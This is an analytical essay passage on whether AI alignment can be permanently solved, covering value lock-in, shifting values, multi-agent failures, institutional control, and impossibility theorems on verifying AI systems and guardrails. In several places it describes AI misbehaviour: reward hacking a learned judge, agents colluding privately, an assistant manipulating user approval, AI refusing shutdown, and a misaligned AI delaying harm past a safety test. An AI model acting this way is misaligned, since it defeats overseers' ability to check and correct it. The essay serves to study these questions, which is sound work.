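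Digital error correction makes the storage part quite believable. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of a file, compares them regularly and, wherever one copy differs from the other two, corrects it to match them. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting a given bit between checks, the majority is wrong only about three times in a trillion. With five copies the figure is about one in 10<sup>17</sup>, and more copies reduce it further.

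However, alignment requires more than storing values correctly. An AI could have a perfect record of its founders' values and still apply them badly in a situation the founders never imagined. If the institution settles such cases by consulting many copies of the same mind, the copies will share the same blind spots. Error correction also preserves any mistakes in the original values.

Carlsmith worries that people who seek permanent safety "grip too hard". One reason to share that worry is that the methods that could keep AI harmless for a million years could also keep a dictator's values in force for just as long. Even a well-meaning generation that felt sure it was right could take away everyone else's chance to disagree. Corrigibility avoids this because people can still change their minds, but they can also change an AI for the worse, so somebody has to keep watching who gives the instructions.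 It might be possible to lock in much less, such as a permanent bar on AI systems seizing power, and leave everything else open to revision. The people who set the bar would still have to define "seizing power" in a way that would hold up in a world they couldn't foresee.

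## Does the problem change too much for any solution to last?

A rule against AI systems seizing power would have to work for machines, customs and governments that don't exist yet. Several writers conclude that no solution to alignment could last, but they point to different changes. Some expect new ways of thinking to keep appearing. Others stress that people's values shift, that AI systems that behave well alone may behave badly together, or that institutions can misuse a system that does exactly what its users want. A good reply to one of these worries often doesn't address the others.

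### New ways of thinking

The most sweeping argument comes from Kaarel Hänni's *alignment is infinite*, a note in his series *An Advent of Thought* (2025). He separates a "big" alignment problem from several small ones. The big problem is to make things go well forever as people or machines get better at thinking. The small ones include creating a single system that is smarter than humanity and fine to create, and ending the present period of danger from AI.

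Hänni considers both small problems quite solvable. Humanity next year already counts as a solution to the first, because it will be a little smarter than humanity now. People could solve the second by understanding the danger and banning AGI. He uses "alignment" very broadly, to cover a civilisation learning new mathematics as well as a company training a new model.

The big problem, he thinks, is infinite in a demanding sense: after any finite amount of progress, more that matters remains undone than people have done. He pictures somebody collecting pieces of different weights, where the weights of all the pieces add up to infinity. An endless supply of pieces isn't enough for this, as two sums illustrate:

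$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots = 2 \qquad\qquad 1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14+\dots = \infty$$

Suppose each term is the difficulty that one new kind of mind adds. In the first sum, each kind adds half as much difficulty as the one before, so the first ten account for 99.9% of the total. In the second sum, the difficulties also shrink, but their total grows without limit, although it takes 12,367 terms to reach 10. If lessons from the early kinds carried over well enough to the later ones, new kinds of mind could keep appearing forever while alignment was practically finished, as in the first sum. Hänni asserts that mathematics is infinite in his demanding sense, and argues that if it is, thinking and technology must be too. He gives little argument for the claim about mathematics itself.

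Hänni also argues that nobody could write the rules in advance because people can seldom see a new way of thinking clearly enough to analyse it until somebody is already using it, or is about to. Understanding it also tends to require practice with it. He finds it hard to imagine a bright person in 1900 identifying the internet as a force that people should manage and then working out how. Similarly, nobody before Euclid's time could have understood the axiomatic method, in which mathematicians derive theorems from stated assumptions, well without inventing it. Kurt Gödel and others discovered some of the most important facts about the method roughly two thousand years later.

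This seems right as history, but people had decades to adjust to the internet after it arrived. If Yudkowsky is right that a misaligned AI above some level of ability would leave no second attempt, people would have to prepare for the kind of thing Hänni thinks they can't prepare for. Hänni concludes that it would be a tremendously bad idea to make a separate artificial mind more intelligent than humanity any time soon, and maybe ever. He would rather people became smarter themselves.

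One objection is that endless thinking might need only one method. A commenter on *An Advent of Thought* who disagrees with the series in general accepts that there are endlessly many concepts to learn and endlessly many effective strategies for thinking about them. That leaves open whether a finite "Grand Method" could generate the strategies. Hänni replies that this is roughly like asking for a fixed protocol for doing all of mathematics or science. He doesn't think it helps to look instead for a method for finding methods, because he sees no reason why the higher levels should be any easier.

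But a finite computer program that goes on doing mathematics indefinitely seems possible. For example, a complete description of the present world would probably be finite, and a simulation started from it would contain mathematicians who kept working. Hänni accepts that something like this could get very far. He says it would have to keep reinventing itself at nearly every level, so he wouldn't call it a fixed protocol, though he admits he could make that notion more precise.

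This reply concedes a lot. Leike and his colleagues don't need a fixed protocol. They hope to build AI systems that invent new alignment methods as new problems appear. If they succeed, people will have finished their share of the work, even though the work never ends. In a footnote, Hänni acknowledges that someone could accept his whole argument and still expect AI systems to handle the endless challenges. He thinks such futures would contain basically nothing meaningfully human, but says his notes up to that point don't justify this claim.

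Hänni also grants that at any particular time, making a smarter system that is fine to make is "totally a finite problem". He even thinks some text probably exists that gives the source code for a mind that would destroy any AGI anyone builds, resist human attempts to disable it for a century, and then destroy itself. But he denies that people could write one textbook beforehand and follow it through a long period of growing intelligence. He thinks they would need to keep adding to "an infinite alignment library".

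The finite problem is the pressing one for anyone deciding whether to train the next model. In a discussion on *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a page of short posts by the AI safety writer Wei Dai, one commenter notes that some kinds of progress have deadlines. Saying that these fields must be fully solved is misleading, but so is suggesting that they contain nothing anyone has to solve in time. Another commenter agrees that the question is whether people understand enough for a particular step to be safe. A surgeon can safely remove an appendix before medicine is complete. In alignment, however, developers keep taking new steps, and each could require a different understanding to be safe.

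Hänni's argument also applies only to those who want to become smarter without limit. He thinks almost any values would give someone reason to do this, since more intelligence helps with almost any project. His exception is a being that wants only to launch simple probes that turn planets into diamond. A less exotic exception would be a society that stopped at a level of AI it considered good enough. Ambition might lead most people to go further, but fear of the next step could stop them.

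### Values that move

The people who use AI would keep changing even if AI designs stopped. Großmann argues that "human values" don't give an AI system a single, stable target. A person's instructions to an AI can differ from what the person wants, and either can differ from what would be good for them. Different people also want different things. He cites Jha and colleagues (2026), who show that improving alignment in one sense can make it worse in another.

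*Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* gives the example of an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, shaped by positive feedback from users, that made the model excessively flattering. Many users still rated it highly, but OpenAI withdrew the update. The model had learned to do what users rewarded, which wasn't the same as being useful to them. The post finds problems with other possible targets for alignment too. Shareholders want profit, majorities can oppress minorities, and developers are a small and unrepresentative group. An AI might discover the correct morality for itself, but people couldn't check its answer without already trusting it.

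New facts can change what the right behaviour is even when values stay the same. Großmann imagines an AI that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. If a new pathogen later turns out to rely on a closely related interaction, the same help could become dangerous. By Großmann's standard, the AI still wasn't misaligned when it gave the help. He argues that people should judge alignment by a target they fixed in advance, as a court judges negligence by what someone could have known at the time. Otherwise they could call almost any bad outcome "unintended", and alignment would be impossible by definition. Once the link to the pathogen is known, the developer has a reason to change the rules.

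AI systems may also change the values by which people judge them, which Großmann calls "performative target shift". For instance, people who spend years working alongside AI agents may become more willing to let AI act on its own. The formula from *Beyond Static Models* scores a model by how badly it fits people's preferences at a given time, so a model could improve its score by changing those preferences. Suppose 60% of users approve of how an assistant behaves. If better behaviour would raise approval to 70%, but persuading users that the old behaviour was fine would raise it to 80%, training based only on approval would favour persuasion.

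Banning AI from changing people's minds would go too far, because good teachers change minds too. Developers would need to distinguish legitimate persuasion from manipulation, which Dai suspects is very hard. He thinks a defence against AI manipulation may require an account of what makes philosophical reasoning good, and developing one might take at least several decades, judging from comparable fields.

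The category-mistake post compares alignment to marriage and diplomacy. People change over twenty years of marriage and may come to share only some of their spouse's values, so successful couples keep renegotiating. Countries form alliances and break them when their priorities change. The few permanent, stable alliances the post finds, such as Monaco's with France and Bhutan's with India, involve very unequal partners or unusual geography. The post says AI is more likely than humanity to be the stronger partner in such an alliance.

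These comparisons are good evidence that some negotiation will never end, but weaker evidence that the danger will never end. A couple can argue about money for forty years without either fearing that the other will harm them. Developers can also retrain an AI, copy it and run the same test on it a thousand times, which nobody can do with a spouse. They may lose some of these advantages if AI becomes capable enough to resist them, but that depends on how well alignment goes, not on whether values change.

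One commenter on the post thinks most societies already have a workable answer to whose values count. Healthy adults may generally make their own decisions unless these would significantly harm others. By extension, people may use AI to help themselves but not to hurt anyone, which is roughly what most AI companies' usage policies say. This rule works well in clear cases, such as a burglar asking how to pick a lock, but is less helpful where people disagree about what counts as harm, as they do about pornography and political speech.

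Großmann discusses a proposal by Gabriel and Keeling (2025) to align AI with principles that come from a fair process instead of with one fixed set of values. He finds this more plausible than assuming a single correct morality, but objects that it only moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. He is right that somebody has to choose the process, but that may be a much easier choice. Politicians who can't agree about taxes usually accept the same rules for voting on them. People could finish designing such a process and then run it for centuries while its decisions kept changing. It would still be exposed to performative target shift, since citizens who had spent years talking to AI would bring its influence into the process.

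Carlsmith's narrow definition of Safety avoids most of these disputes. People with almost any values would not want flagrantly rogue behaviour, so a method that prevented it wouldn't become outdated when opinions changed.

What counts as rogue behaviour could still change. If people came to believe that some AI systems had a right to refuse shutdown, a refusal might no longer count as rogue. If AI had gradually persuaded people of this, the outcome could resemble a loss of control even if no AI had done anything forbidden. Carlsmith's definition excludes cases where people hand over power without manipulation or coercion, so whether it covers this case again depends largely on what counts as manipulation. Changing values are therefore a weak objection to the idea that preventing an AI coup could have a lasting solution, but a much stronger objection to claims that developers could settle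 once how an AI should influence the people it talks to.

### Aligned parts and misaligned wholes

Developers usually train and test one model at a time, but people use models inside companies, markets and police forces. Großmann argues that alignment "does not compose", meaning that individually aligned systems can be misaligned as a group.

His simplest example has only one AI system in it. He cites a study of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues (2018), in which a model uses crime records to decide where to send police. A toy version with invented numbers shows how this goes wrong:

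1. Two districts have exactly the same amount of crime. A patrol records one crime on each day it spends in either.
2. The police have so far spent 11 days in the north and 10 in the south, so the records show 11 crimes in the north and 10 in the south.
3. The model sends the patrol wherever the records show more crime, which is the north.
4. The patrol records a twelfth crime there, which gives the model a stronger reason to choose the north again.

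After 100 days, the records show 111 crimes in the north and 10 in the south, so the north appears to have 92% of the crime. The officers recorded only real crimes, and the model followed its instructions. Ensign and colleagues likewise found that a runaway loop can occur even when the police observe crime accurately wherever they go.

In this toy version the repair is easy. If the department divides the number of crimes recorded in each district by the number of days its patrol spent there, both districts have a rate of one a day. But somebody has to notice the loop first, and testing the model on its own wouldn't reveal it, because the fault lies in how the police use the model's output to collect its next data.

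Groups of AI agents can go wrong in other ways. Großmann reports several results from 2026:

- Shen and colleagues built organisations of agents from models trained to follow Claude's constitution. The organisations achieved business goals more effectively than single agents did, but their solutions followed the constitution's ethical principles less well.
- Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared cooperative goal. When the agents could talk privately, they sometimes pursued conflicting goals and the group performed worse, although nobody had told them to collude. Talk of collusion didn't always lead to collusion.
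- De Marzo and colleagues counted an agent as aligned if it followed its own default opinion. Pressure to conform could drive a whole population of agents to the opposite opinion.
- Bajaj and colleagues kept the models and prompts the same and changed only the order in which the agents interacted. This could substantially alter the group's decisions.

Großmann admits that these studies use different notions of alignment and that none establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. This matters most for the experiment by Shen and colleagues. If each model had small ethical flaws that didn't show when it worked alone, teamwork might have exposed rather than created them. The results are good evidence that developers should test groups as well as individuals, but weaker evidence that better individual alignment wouldn't help.

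Some failures would remain even if every AI assistant worked perfectly. If 50,000 residents each asked an assistant for a well-argued letter about a new road, every assistant could do what its user intended, but the planning office couldn't read all the letters. Großmann cites Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2026), who point out that many institutions depend on this kind of work being slow and expensive. Improving individual assistants wouldn't fix the problem unless they began refusing reasonable requests.

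A familiar answer from safety engineers is to examine the whole system. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), its fellow Jeffrey Snover argues that talk of "AI safety" wrongly treats AI as a system rather than as a component of one. He wants people to start building safe systems instead of waiting for AI to be safe. Aircraft makers, for example, test the finished aeroplane as well as its parts.

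An aircraft maker, however, decides which parts go into the aeroplane, while nobody decides which agents meet on the internet. A hundred kinds of agent form 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three, and people would add new kinds before anyone had tested every combination, so researchers would need methods that work for groups in general. Großmann mentions a proposal by Truong and colleagues (2026) to evaluate whether rules, monitoring, sanctions and repairs stop agents from overusing shared resources. Human societies rely on similar measures and need people to keep operating them.

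Großmann doubts that alignment for whole groups would solve the problem either, because it returns when a group deals with other people and institutions. He also considers the objection that alignment is meant to prevent catastrophes, not every bad side effect. He answers that nobody can reliably identify catastrophic risks in advance, since small changes in a complex society can spread and grow. That is a fair reason to watch for surprises, but it doesn't make every surprise equally likely to be catastrophic. The flood of letters is a nuisance that a planning office could probably handle by changing its procedures. It would be more worrying if many AI systems, none of them seeking power, gradually took over so many decisions that people couldn't regain control.

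### Who controls the aligned machine?

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, thinks his colleagues focus too much on AI systems and too little on the people who own them. In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025), he argues that alignment is enough for safety only if the combined effects of many systems don't cause a catastrophe and the people in control are reliably benevolent and responsible. He considers both conditions highly uncertain.

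He expects that if AI transforms the world and humanity survives, either one coalition will monopolise the technology or it will spread. He thinks it will probably spread, as transformative technologies have before. Nuclear weapons could have given one country a form of global control in the 1940s, but no country managed to dominate the world. He thinks that once powerful AI has spread, some leading developers will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless.

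Nuclear technology is also his main comparison. He writes that its technical "alignment" problem is virtually solved, because it reliably produces energy or destroys cities when its users want it to. People remain in danger of nuclear war for institutional reasons. He draws a similar conclusion about AI and wants the safety community to concentrate on building governments' capacity, making companies more transparent and accountable, and preparing for disasters.

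Casper's comparison partly supports the solution view. In it, engineers have practically solved the technical problem, but the struggle over who uses the result never ends. In the discussion below his post, Casper says it is more likely than not that people are already good enough at alignment. On the technical question, he is therefore close to Garriga-Alonso, who expects current methods to be enough.

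A warhead also has no goals of its own. One commenter complains that Casper leaves out the danger that alignment research began with, an AI with its own goals and no concern for human survival. If that danger is real and still unsolved, AI in 2025 resembled a nuclear weapon that might choose its own target, and technical work deserved more attention than Casper gave it.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, makes a similar objection. He thinks technical success is necessary, though he denies that alignment researchers generally think it would be enough. Without it, more and more people will get access to a recipe for powerful AI that doesn't care whether humans live. In a follow-up that also appears to be his, he compares the problem to biosafety. Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, and level 4 is the strictest. He is infuriated that the Wuhan Institute of Virology studies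 potential pandemic viruses at level 2, but he doesn't conclude that inventing level 4 was a waste of time. He thinks some people should make the best precautions cheaper and easier to use, others should persuade laboratories to adopt them, and others should argue against doing the riskiest research at all.

The same comment sets out what avoiding extinction would take. People must either never build superintelligence, or both find adequate safety practices and make sure that the relevant developers follow them. If somebody does build it, the chance of success is roughly

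$$P(\text{practices exist}) \times P(\text{developers follow them, given that they exist})$$

Suppose there is a 90% chance that safety practices would work if followed, and a 30% chance that developers follow them. The chance of success is then 27%. Perfecting the practices would raise it only to 30%, while doubling the chance that developers follow them would raise it to 54%. If the two starting figures were reversed, technical work would bring the larger gain. Casper's advice makes sense if alignment is already nearly good enough. Byrnes expects future AI to make alignment much harder, so he would put the chance that the practices work far below 90%.

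Casper replies that he is glad level 4 exists and isn't against alignment solutions, but he thinks leading AI companies and their allies give alignment more attention than its usefulness justifies. He adds that progress in alignment can speed up AI development and make misuse more dangerous, since an obedient system obeys criminals too. Biosafety equipment rarely has this drawback. A better air filter, for example, doesn't make a virus more useful to a terrorist.

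Another commenter disputes the word "neverending", arguing that people will hand control to some successor, perhaps aligned AI or more intelligent humans, during a highly pivotal period of at most a few decades. Much of this handover, in the commenter's view, is a technical task. The commenter expects the successors to be so much more competent that today's institutional problems will become obsolete, because being smarter solves most coordination problems. Some arguably institutional problems will remain, but people alive now will have little influence over them.

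Casper suspects that this view assumes ordinary institutions inevitably will, or should, lose control to a small group. The commenter denies this and says institutions would change as they did when democracy and the internet spread.

The commenter may be right that the present difficulties won't last forever, but it is much less clear that intelligence will remove the difficulty of getting powerful parties to cooperate. Smarter rivals can reach better agreements but also find better ways to break them. One commenter on *Wei Dai's Shortform* observes that people have found no lasting solution to "alignment of powerful humans" in 10,000 years. Dai thinks the economics of AGI may favour concentrated power so strongly that no good solution exists. Even if the commenter on Casper's post is right, governments can change hands many times in a few decades, and the safeguards would have to survive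 every change.

### Wicked problems

In 1973 the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber distinguished what they called wicked problems, such as deciding how to reduce crime or where to build a motorway, from tame ones, such as solving an equation or a chess puzzle. A tame problem can be extremely hard, but people can say exactly what it is and recognise a solution when they find one. People can't agree on how to state a wicked problem, and it has no natural stopping point, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. Every serious attempt also changes the situation, so nobody can start again from the same place. According to the category-mistake post, Dan Hendrycks applies the idea to AI safety and describes wicked problems as ones that "carry ambiguous requirements, and often produce unintended consequences".

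The description best fits the argument from moving values. People disagree about what an AI should value, and an AI that millions of them use may change their opinions before they settle the dispute. Casper's institutional challenge fits nearly as well, because citizens will always disagree about how much power a government or a company should have. The description only partly fits failures in groups of AI systems. People may fail to foresee a runaway loop, but once the police department in the toy example understands its loop, it can fix the calculation and check that the fix works.

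Hänni's argument fits worst, although only he argues that the work is literally endless. He models alignment on mathematics, whose problems are tame. Mathematicians finish individual proofs all the time, though they never run out of theorems to prove. Rogue behaviour is also fairly tame, at least in flagrant cases. Whether an AI has copied itself to someone else's computer is a question of fact, and people with very different politics can agree on the answer if the AI hasn't hidden the evidence.

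## Do impossibility theorems rule out a final solution?

People who agree on what counts as rogue behaviour still need to know whether a particular AI system will ever engage in it. Since the 1930s, mathematicians have proved that no procedure can answer certain questions about programs in every case, and several recent papers apply these results to AI. Some conclude that nobody can ever finish the work of making AI safe. The older theorems are sound, but they show only that no single procedure can check every possible system.

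### A program that does the opposite

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, assume that a perfect judge exists. This program examines an AI system's input and output and returns 1 if the output is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. They then ask whether anyone could write a verifier, a program that reads any AI system's code and correctly reports, in finite time, whether the judge would approve every output the system could give.

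To show that nobody can, they suppose that a verifier exists and build a system to defeat it:

1. The new system contains the verifier and a copy of its own code. This is possible because a running program can copy the part of the computer's memory that holds its instructions.
2. Whenever the system receives an input, it runs the verifier on that code.
3. If the verifier returns "aligned", the system gives an output that the judge rejects.
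4. If the verifier returns "misaligned", the system gives only outputs that the judge approves.

The verifier is wrong in both cases, so no verifier can be right about every system. Alan Turing used a similar argument in 1936 to show that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Henry Gordon Rice published the general result in 1953. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, provided that some programs have the property and others don't. No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as its length.

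So nobody can write a procedure that correctly judges every possible AI system. But people might still build an aligned system and prove that it is aligned. For example, suppose a system answers every question with "I can't help with that", and that answer counts as aligned. Anyone who reads the system's one line of code can prove it is aligned. Melo and colleagues stress that their result is about an "arbitrary" AI.

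Mathematics has a close parallel. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no procedure can determine, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in positive whole numbers. Wiles still proved that none of the equations in Fermat's Last Theorem has such a solution.

A verifier can also avoid mistakes by sometimes returning "don't know". Suppose it returns "aligned" only when it has found a proof. The contrary system gets "don't know" when it runs this verifier on its own code, and with a small change to its rules, it then behaves well. The verifier has failed to recognise a safe system, but it hasn't made an error.

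Real computers have finite memory, so in principle somebody could check every state a system can reach. But a single megabit of memory has about 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible states. Melo and colleagues add that checking one computer in this way takes a much bigger computer, which would itself need checking. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) points out that, strictly speaking, Rice's theorem doesn't apply to today's language models, because they accept inputs of limited length and calculate with limited precision. But checking even simple properties of a neural network is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network.

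### Building from proven parts

Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should start from a finite set of models and operations that they have proved to have the desired property, rather than train arbitrary systems and try to align them afterwards. Developers would combine these models and operations only in ways that preserve the property, which produces an infinite family of systems that are all proved to have it.

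One of their examples is a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. Its training doesn't strictly prevent it from answering 1.3, which isn't a possible probability. If the developer adds a final step that turns every number above 1 into 1 and every number below 0 into 0, the answer will always be between 0 and 1. This can be proved for every possible picture without understanding how the network recognises cats.

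The same method could work for alignment. The system runs the judge on each output from the model and replaces any output the judge rejects with a dummy output that the judge is known to approve. The system then never gives an output that the judge rejects, whatever model is inside it.

The model has to stop, however, or the judge will never receive an output to examine. Developers of language models already ensure this by limiting the length of each answer. An AI agent is harder to stop because it runs a model in a loop that might never end. Melo and colleagues would force the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They suggest a limit of around 2<sup>80</sup> steps, which would take a machine performing 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second about two weeks. They would also allow only about 32 final states, so that specialists could examine each one carefully.

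These guarantees make the system slower, because the judge has to run on every output, and less useful, because of the dummy outputs. The time limit also rules out an agent that runs indefinitely, such as one that manages a power station for years without a restart.

The main difficulty is writing the judge, which Melo and colleagues leave to others. Checking whether a number lies between 0 and 1 takes one line of code, but a judge of whether a business plan is harmful would have to predict the plan's effects and weigh them, which would bring back the disputes about whose values count. A developer could train another neural network as the judge, but the proof would then show only that the system never gives an output which that network rejects. The model might still reward hack by learning to produce harmful outputs that the network wrongly approves.

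### What a checker has to give up

Agarwal describes the choice developers face as a trilemma. A checker is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if it finishes in a reasonable time. A checker can have any two of these properties, but Agarwal argues that it cannot have all three. An exact solver can be sound and complete, but it may take exponentially long. A method that calculates guaranteed limits on a network's outputs can be sound and tractable, but it covers only some inputs. Approving every system that scores well enough on a set of tests is tractable, but it lets some misaligned systems through. Agarwal places all current alignment evaluations in this last group.

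To illustrate the trade-off, Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 internal nodes to give an output of at least 0.5 throughout a square region of inputs. A fast and sound method could certify that minimum on up to 49% of the region. For the whole region, it could guarantee only an output of at least 0.0002. This shows the limits of one fast method more than it confirms the theorem, because a slower, exact solver could probably determine whether such a small network meets the 0.5 minimum throughout the region.

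Part of Agarwal's proof also applies only to checkers that test a system from outside. In the example, a system takes a number between 0 and 1, outputs 1 if the number exceeds a threshold, and counts as aligned if that threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give identical outputs except for inputs between those two values, so a tester who tries none of those inputs can't tell the aligned system from the misaligned one. But a checker that read the code would find the threshold immediately. Developers can read their models' weights, although they understand them poorly, so better ways of interpreting weights might overcome this limit.

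*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper that decides which AI-written programs may run. Suppose programs must never perform a certain operation. The gatekeeper can confirm any violation by running the program until the violation occurs, but it can't confirm every case of compliance this way, because a program that has followed the rule for a million steps may break it on the next.

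One of his examples is a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when he wrote in November 2026. A time limit on programs makes it possible to determine whether a program is safe, but for some programs, a checker that is always right needs about as long as it would take to run the program up to the limit.

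Pérez-Acle also shows that any rulebook that approves only safe programs must miss infinitely many safe programs, at least one of which is hardly longer than the rulebook. If somebody adds that program, the new rulebook will miss another. This comes close to proving that the work never ends, but the missed programs are all safe, so people who stopped extending the rulebook would lose the use of some good programs without becoming any less secure.

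Some computer systems already accept this loss. The eBPF verifier checks small extension programs before they run inside an operating system's core. It rejects any program it can't prove safe, including some that are harmless.

The difficult cases also seem to be rare among ordinary programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short programs at random, and about 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test missed 30% of the unsafe ones, but a 128-step test missed no unsafe programs of any length. He concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". This is less reassuring if a misaligned AI wrote the program, because the AI might delay the harm until after the test. A gatekeeper can guard against this by refusing to run any program that comes without a proof of its safety.

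### Vassilev's proof about guardrails

The most direct attempt to derive the maintenance view from a theorem is *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), by Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Vassilev adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no consistent, finite set of rules can prove every truth of arithmetic. He applies it to guardrails, which are the rules, filters and training measures meant to stop an AI system from producing forbidden output or taking forbidden actions. He calls a system aligned if it processes acceptable prompts and blocks the others, so the paper is mainly about people who misuse AI and contains little about AI that seeks power for itself.

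He uses a version of Gödel's theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. It concerns a checker, a program that accepts a statement only when it has a valid proof. The argument runs as follows:

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts. If there were a longest one, somebody could add harmless text to it and get an even longer prompt that the policy would still forbid.
2. Choose a large number *n*, and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement must therefore be true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
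3. Write a program that searches through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, starting with the shortest. When the checker accepts a proof that the statement is true of some prompt, the program outputs that prompt and stops.
4. This search program is short. It needs a fixed amount of code plus about log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits to record the number *n*. If the fixed code takes 10,000 bits and *n* is one million, the program has about 10,020 bits.
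5. If the search ever succeeded, a program of 10,020 bits would output a prompt that supposedly no program of a million bits or fewer can output. This is a contradiction, so the search never succeeds. The statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, but the checker can't prove it for any of them.

In June 2026, NIST said this proof supports a move away from "one and done" security, because some prompt will always make an AI system disregard its rules. Vassilev therefore recommends that developers constantly search for new attacks, keep updating their guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford.

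This is sensible advice, but it doesn't follow from the proof. The statement that the checker can't prove is about how long a program must be to output a prompt, not whether the prompt breaks the policy. An email filter can block a fraudulent message without calculating the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Vassilev also defines the forbidden prompts as those that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". The search program is limited to these, so the proof never produces a prompt that gets past the guardrails.

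Some guardrails withstand every prompt, such as one that blocks everything, though it is useless. A museum could offer a slightly more useful chatbot that accepts only 50 fixed questions and gives staff-checked answers. It blocks infinitely many other prompts, so Vassilev's argument applies to it, and a checker couldn't prove how complex some of them are. But none of those prompts would get through. The argument therefore can't show that every set of guardrails has a gap.

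Vassilev also offers a version for real systems, which accept prompts of limited length. This version has a further problem, because in one of its two cases the statement about program length is false, but the paper still counts it as a truth that the checker can't prove.

Even if every fixed set of guardrails had a gap, that alone wouldn't justify constant updates, because the updated guardrails would have a gap too. The case for updates depends on facts about attackers, who need time and money to find a gap and may have to start again after an update. Vassilev provides some practical evidence about attacks, citing Zou and colleagues (2025), who found that prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

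Another theorem is closer to what NIST needs because it concerns whether filters work. Großmann cites Ball and colleagues (2026), who construct language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. They also identify settings in which filtering a model's outputs would take impractically long. The result about prompts covers only some models, and it leaves open whether developers could build useful models whose harmful prompts an efficient filter could detect.

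### Proofs that depend on a model of the world

Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular systems, so developers could require one for each important system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of such approaches, each with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, if the world model is right, the AI meets the specification, or at least that its probability of failing to do so is below a given limit.

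For example, an AI might help a laboratory decide which DNA sequences to manufacture. The specification would require the AI to reject sequences that could help somebody make a pathogen. The world model would describe how molecular structures relate to disease. The AI could approve a sequence only after the verifier showed that the risk was below a set limit.

Finding such proofs could be extremely hard, but checking them is much easier. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof, so people don't need to understand the proof or trust the AI that found it. AI progress has made this part of the plan more realistic. Dalrymple runs a £59 million programme on the approach at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In ARIA (2025), he explained that he had dropped a plan to fund a team to develop the necessary AI capabilities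 because he expected many of them to arrive soon anyway.

The guarantee, however, is only as good as the world model and the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for errors in the world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for *n* steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

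For a plan of 1,000 steps, an error rate of one in a million gives at least a 99.9% chance of safety. If the error rate is one in a thousand, the formula guarantees only a 37% chance, even though the proof is correct.

Großmann objects that a sufficiently accurate world model is a lot to assume in an open and changing environment. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably could exist only if accurate world models were possible. That seems right, but people might not be able to understand or check the AI's own model. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to interpret. They suggest covering a range of possible human behaviour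 instead, which would make the proof safer but harder to obtain.

Writing a specification can be difficult in the same way as writing the judge that Melo and colleagues left undefined. Engineers can state precisely that a system must never let anyone log in without the right credentials. It's much harder to define "harmful" advice from a chatbot, because the harm depends on many facts about the user and the world. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* currently funds work closer to the login example, in which teams build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions".

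This approach could make much of the work reusable. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that developers have to repeat ordinary safety tests for each new AI system. With good specifications and a scalable way to verify them, researchers could probably check each new system at a much lower cost. This is a good reason to think part of alignment could be completed.

But the world model would still need checking. Suppose a driverless car has driven safely for a million miles. If human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the old safety estimate may no longer hold. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest that developers monitor systems in use for signs that the world model is wrong and keep a trustworthy backup ready to take over. Developers could also approve a system for a limited period and verify it again before renewing approval.

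### No universal checker, no aligned system, no end to the work

The theorems do rule out a universal checker, a procedure that could examine any AI system and always determine correctly, in finite time, whether it is aligned. This is a problem for a developer who hopes to train whatever works best and then rely on a perfect test to catch any flaws, but it matters less to one who is willing to use only designs that come with a proof.

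Impossibility theorems don't show that nobody can build an aligned system. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) comes close to saying that nobody can, concluding that perfect safety through machine learning is "logically impossible". It argues in part that safe systems have "measure zero" among all possible systems, which roughly means that a system picked at random would almost never be safe. But a square's diagonal also has zero area, and anyone can put a pencil on it by aiming for it. Training doesn't pick systems at random either. The paper also counts a system as safe only if somebody has proved that no possible input could make it cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith's definition of solving alignment doesn't require such a proof.

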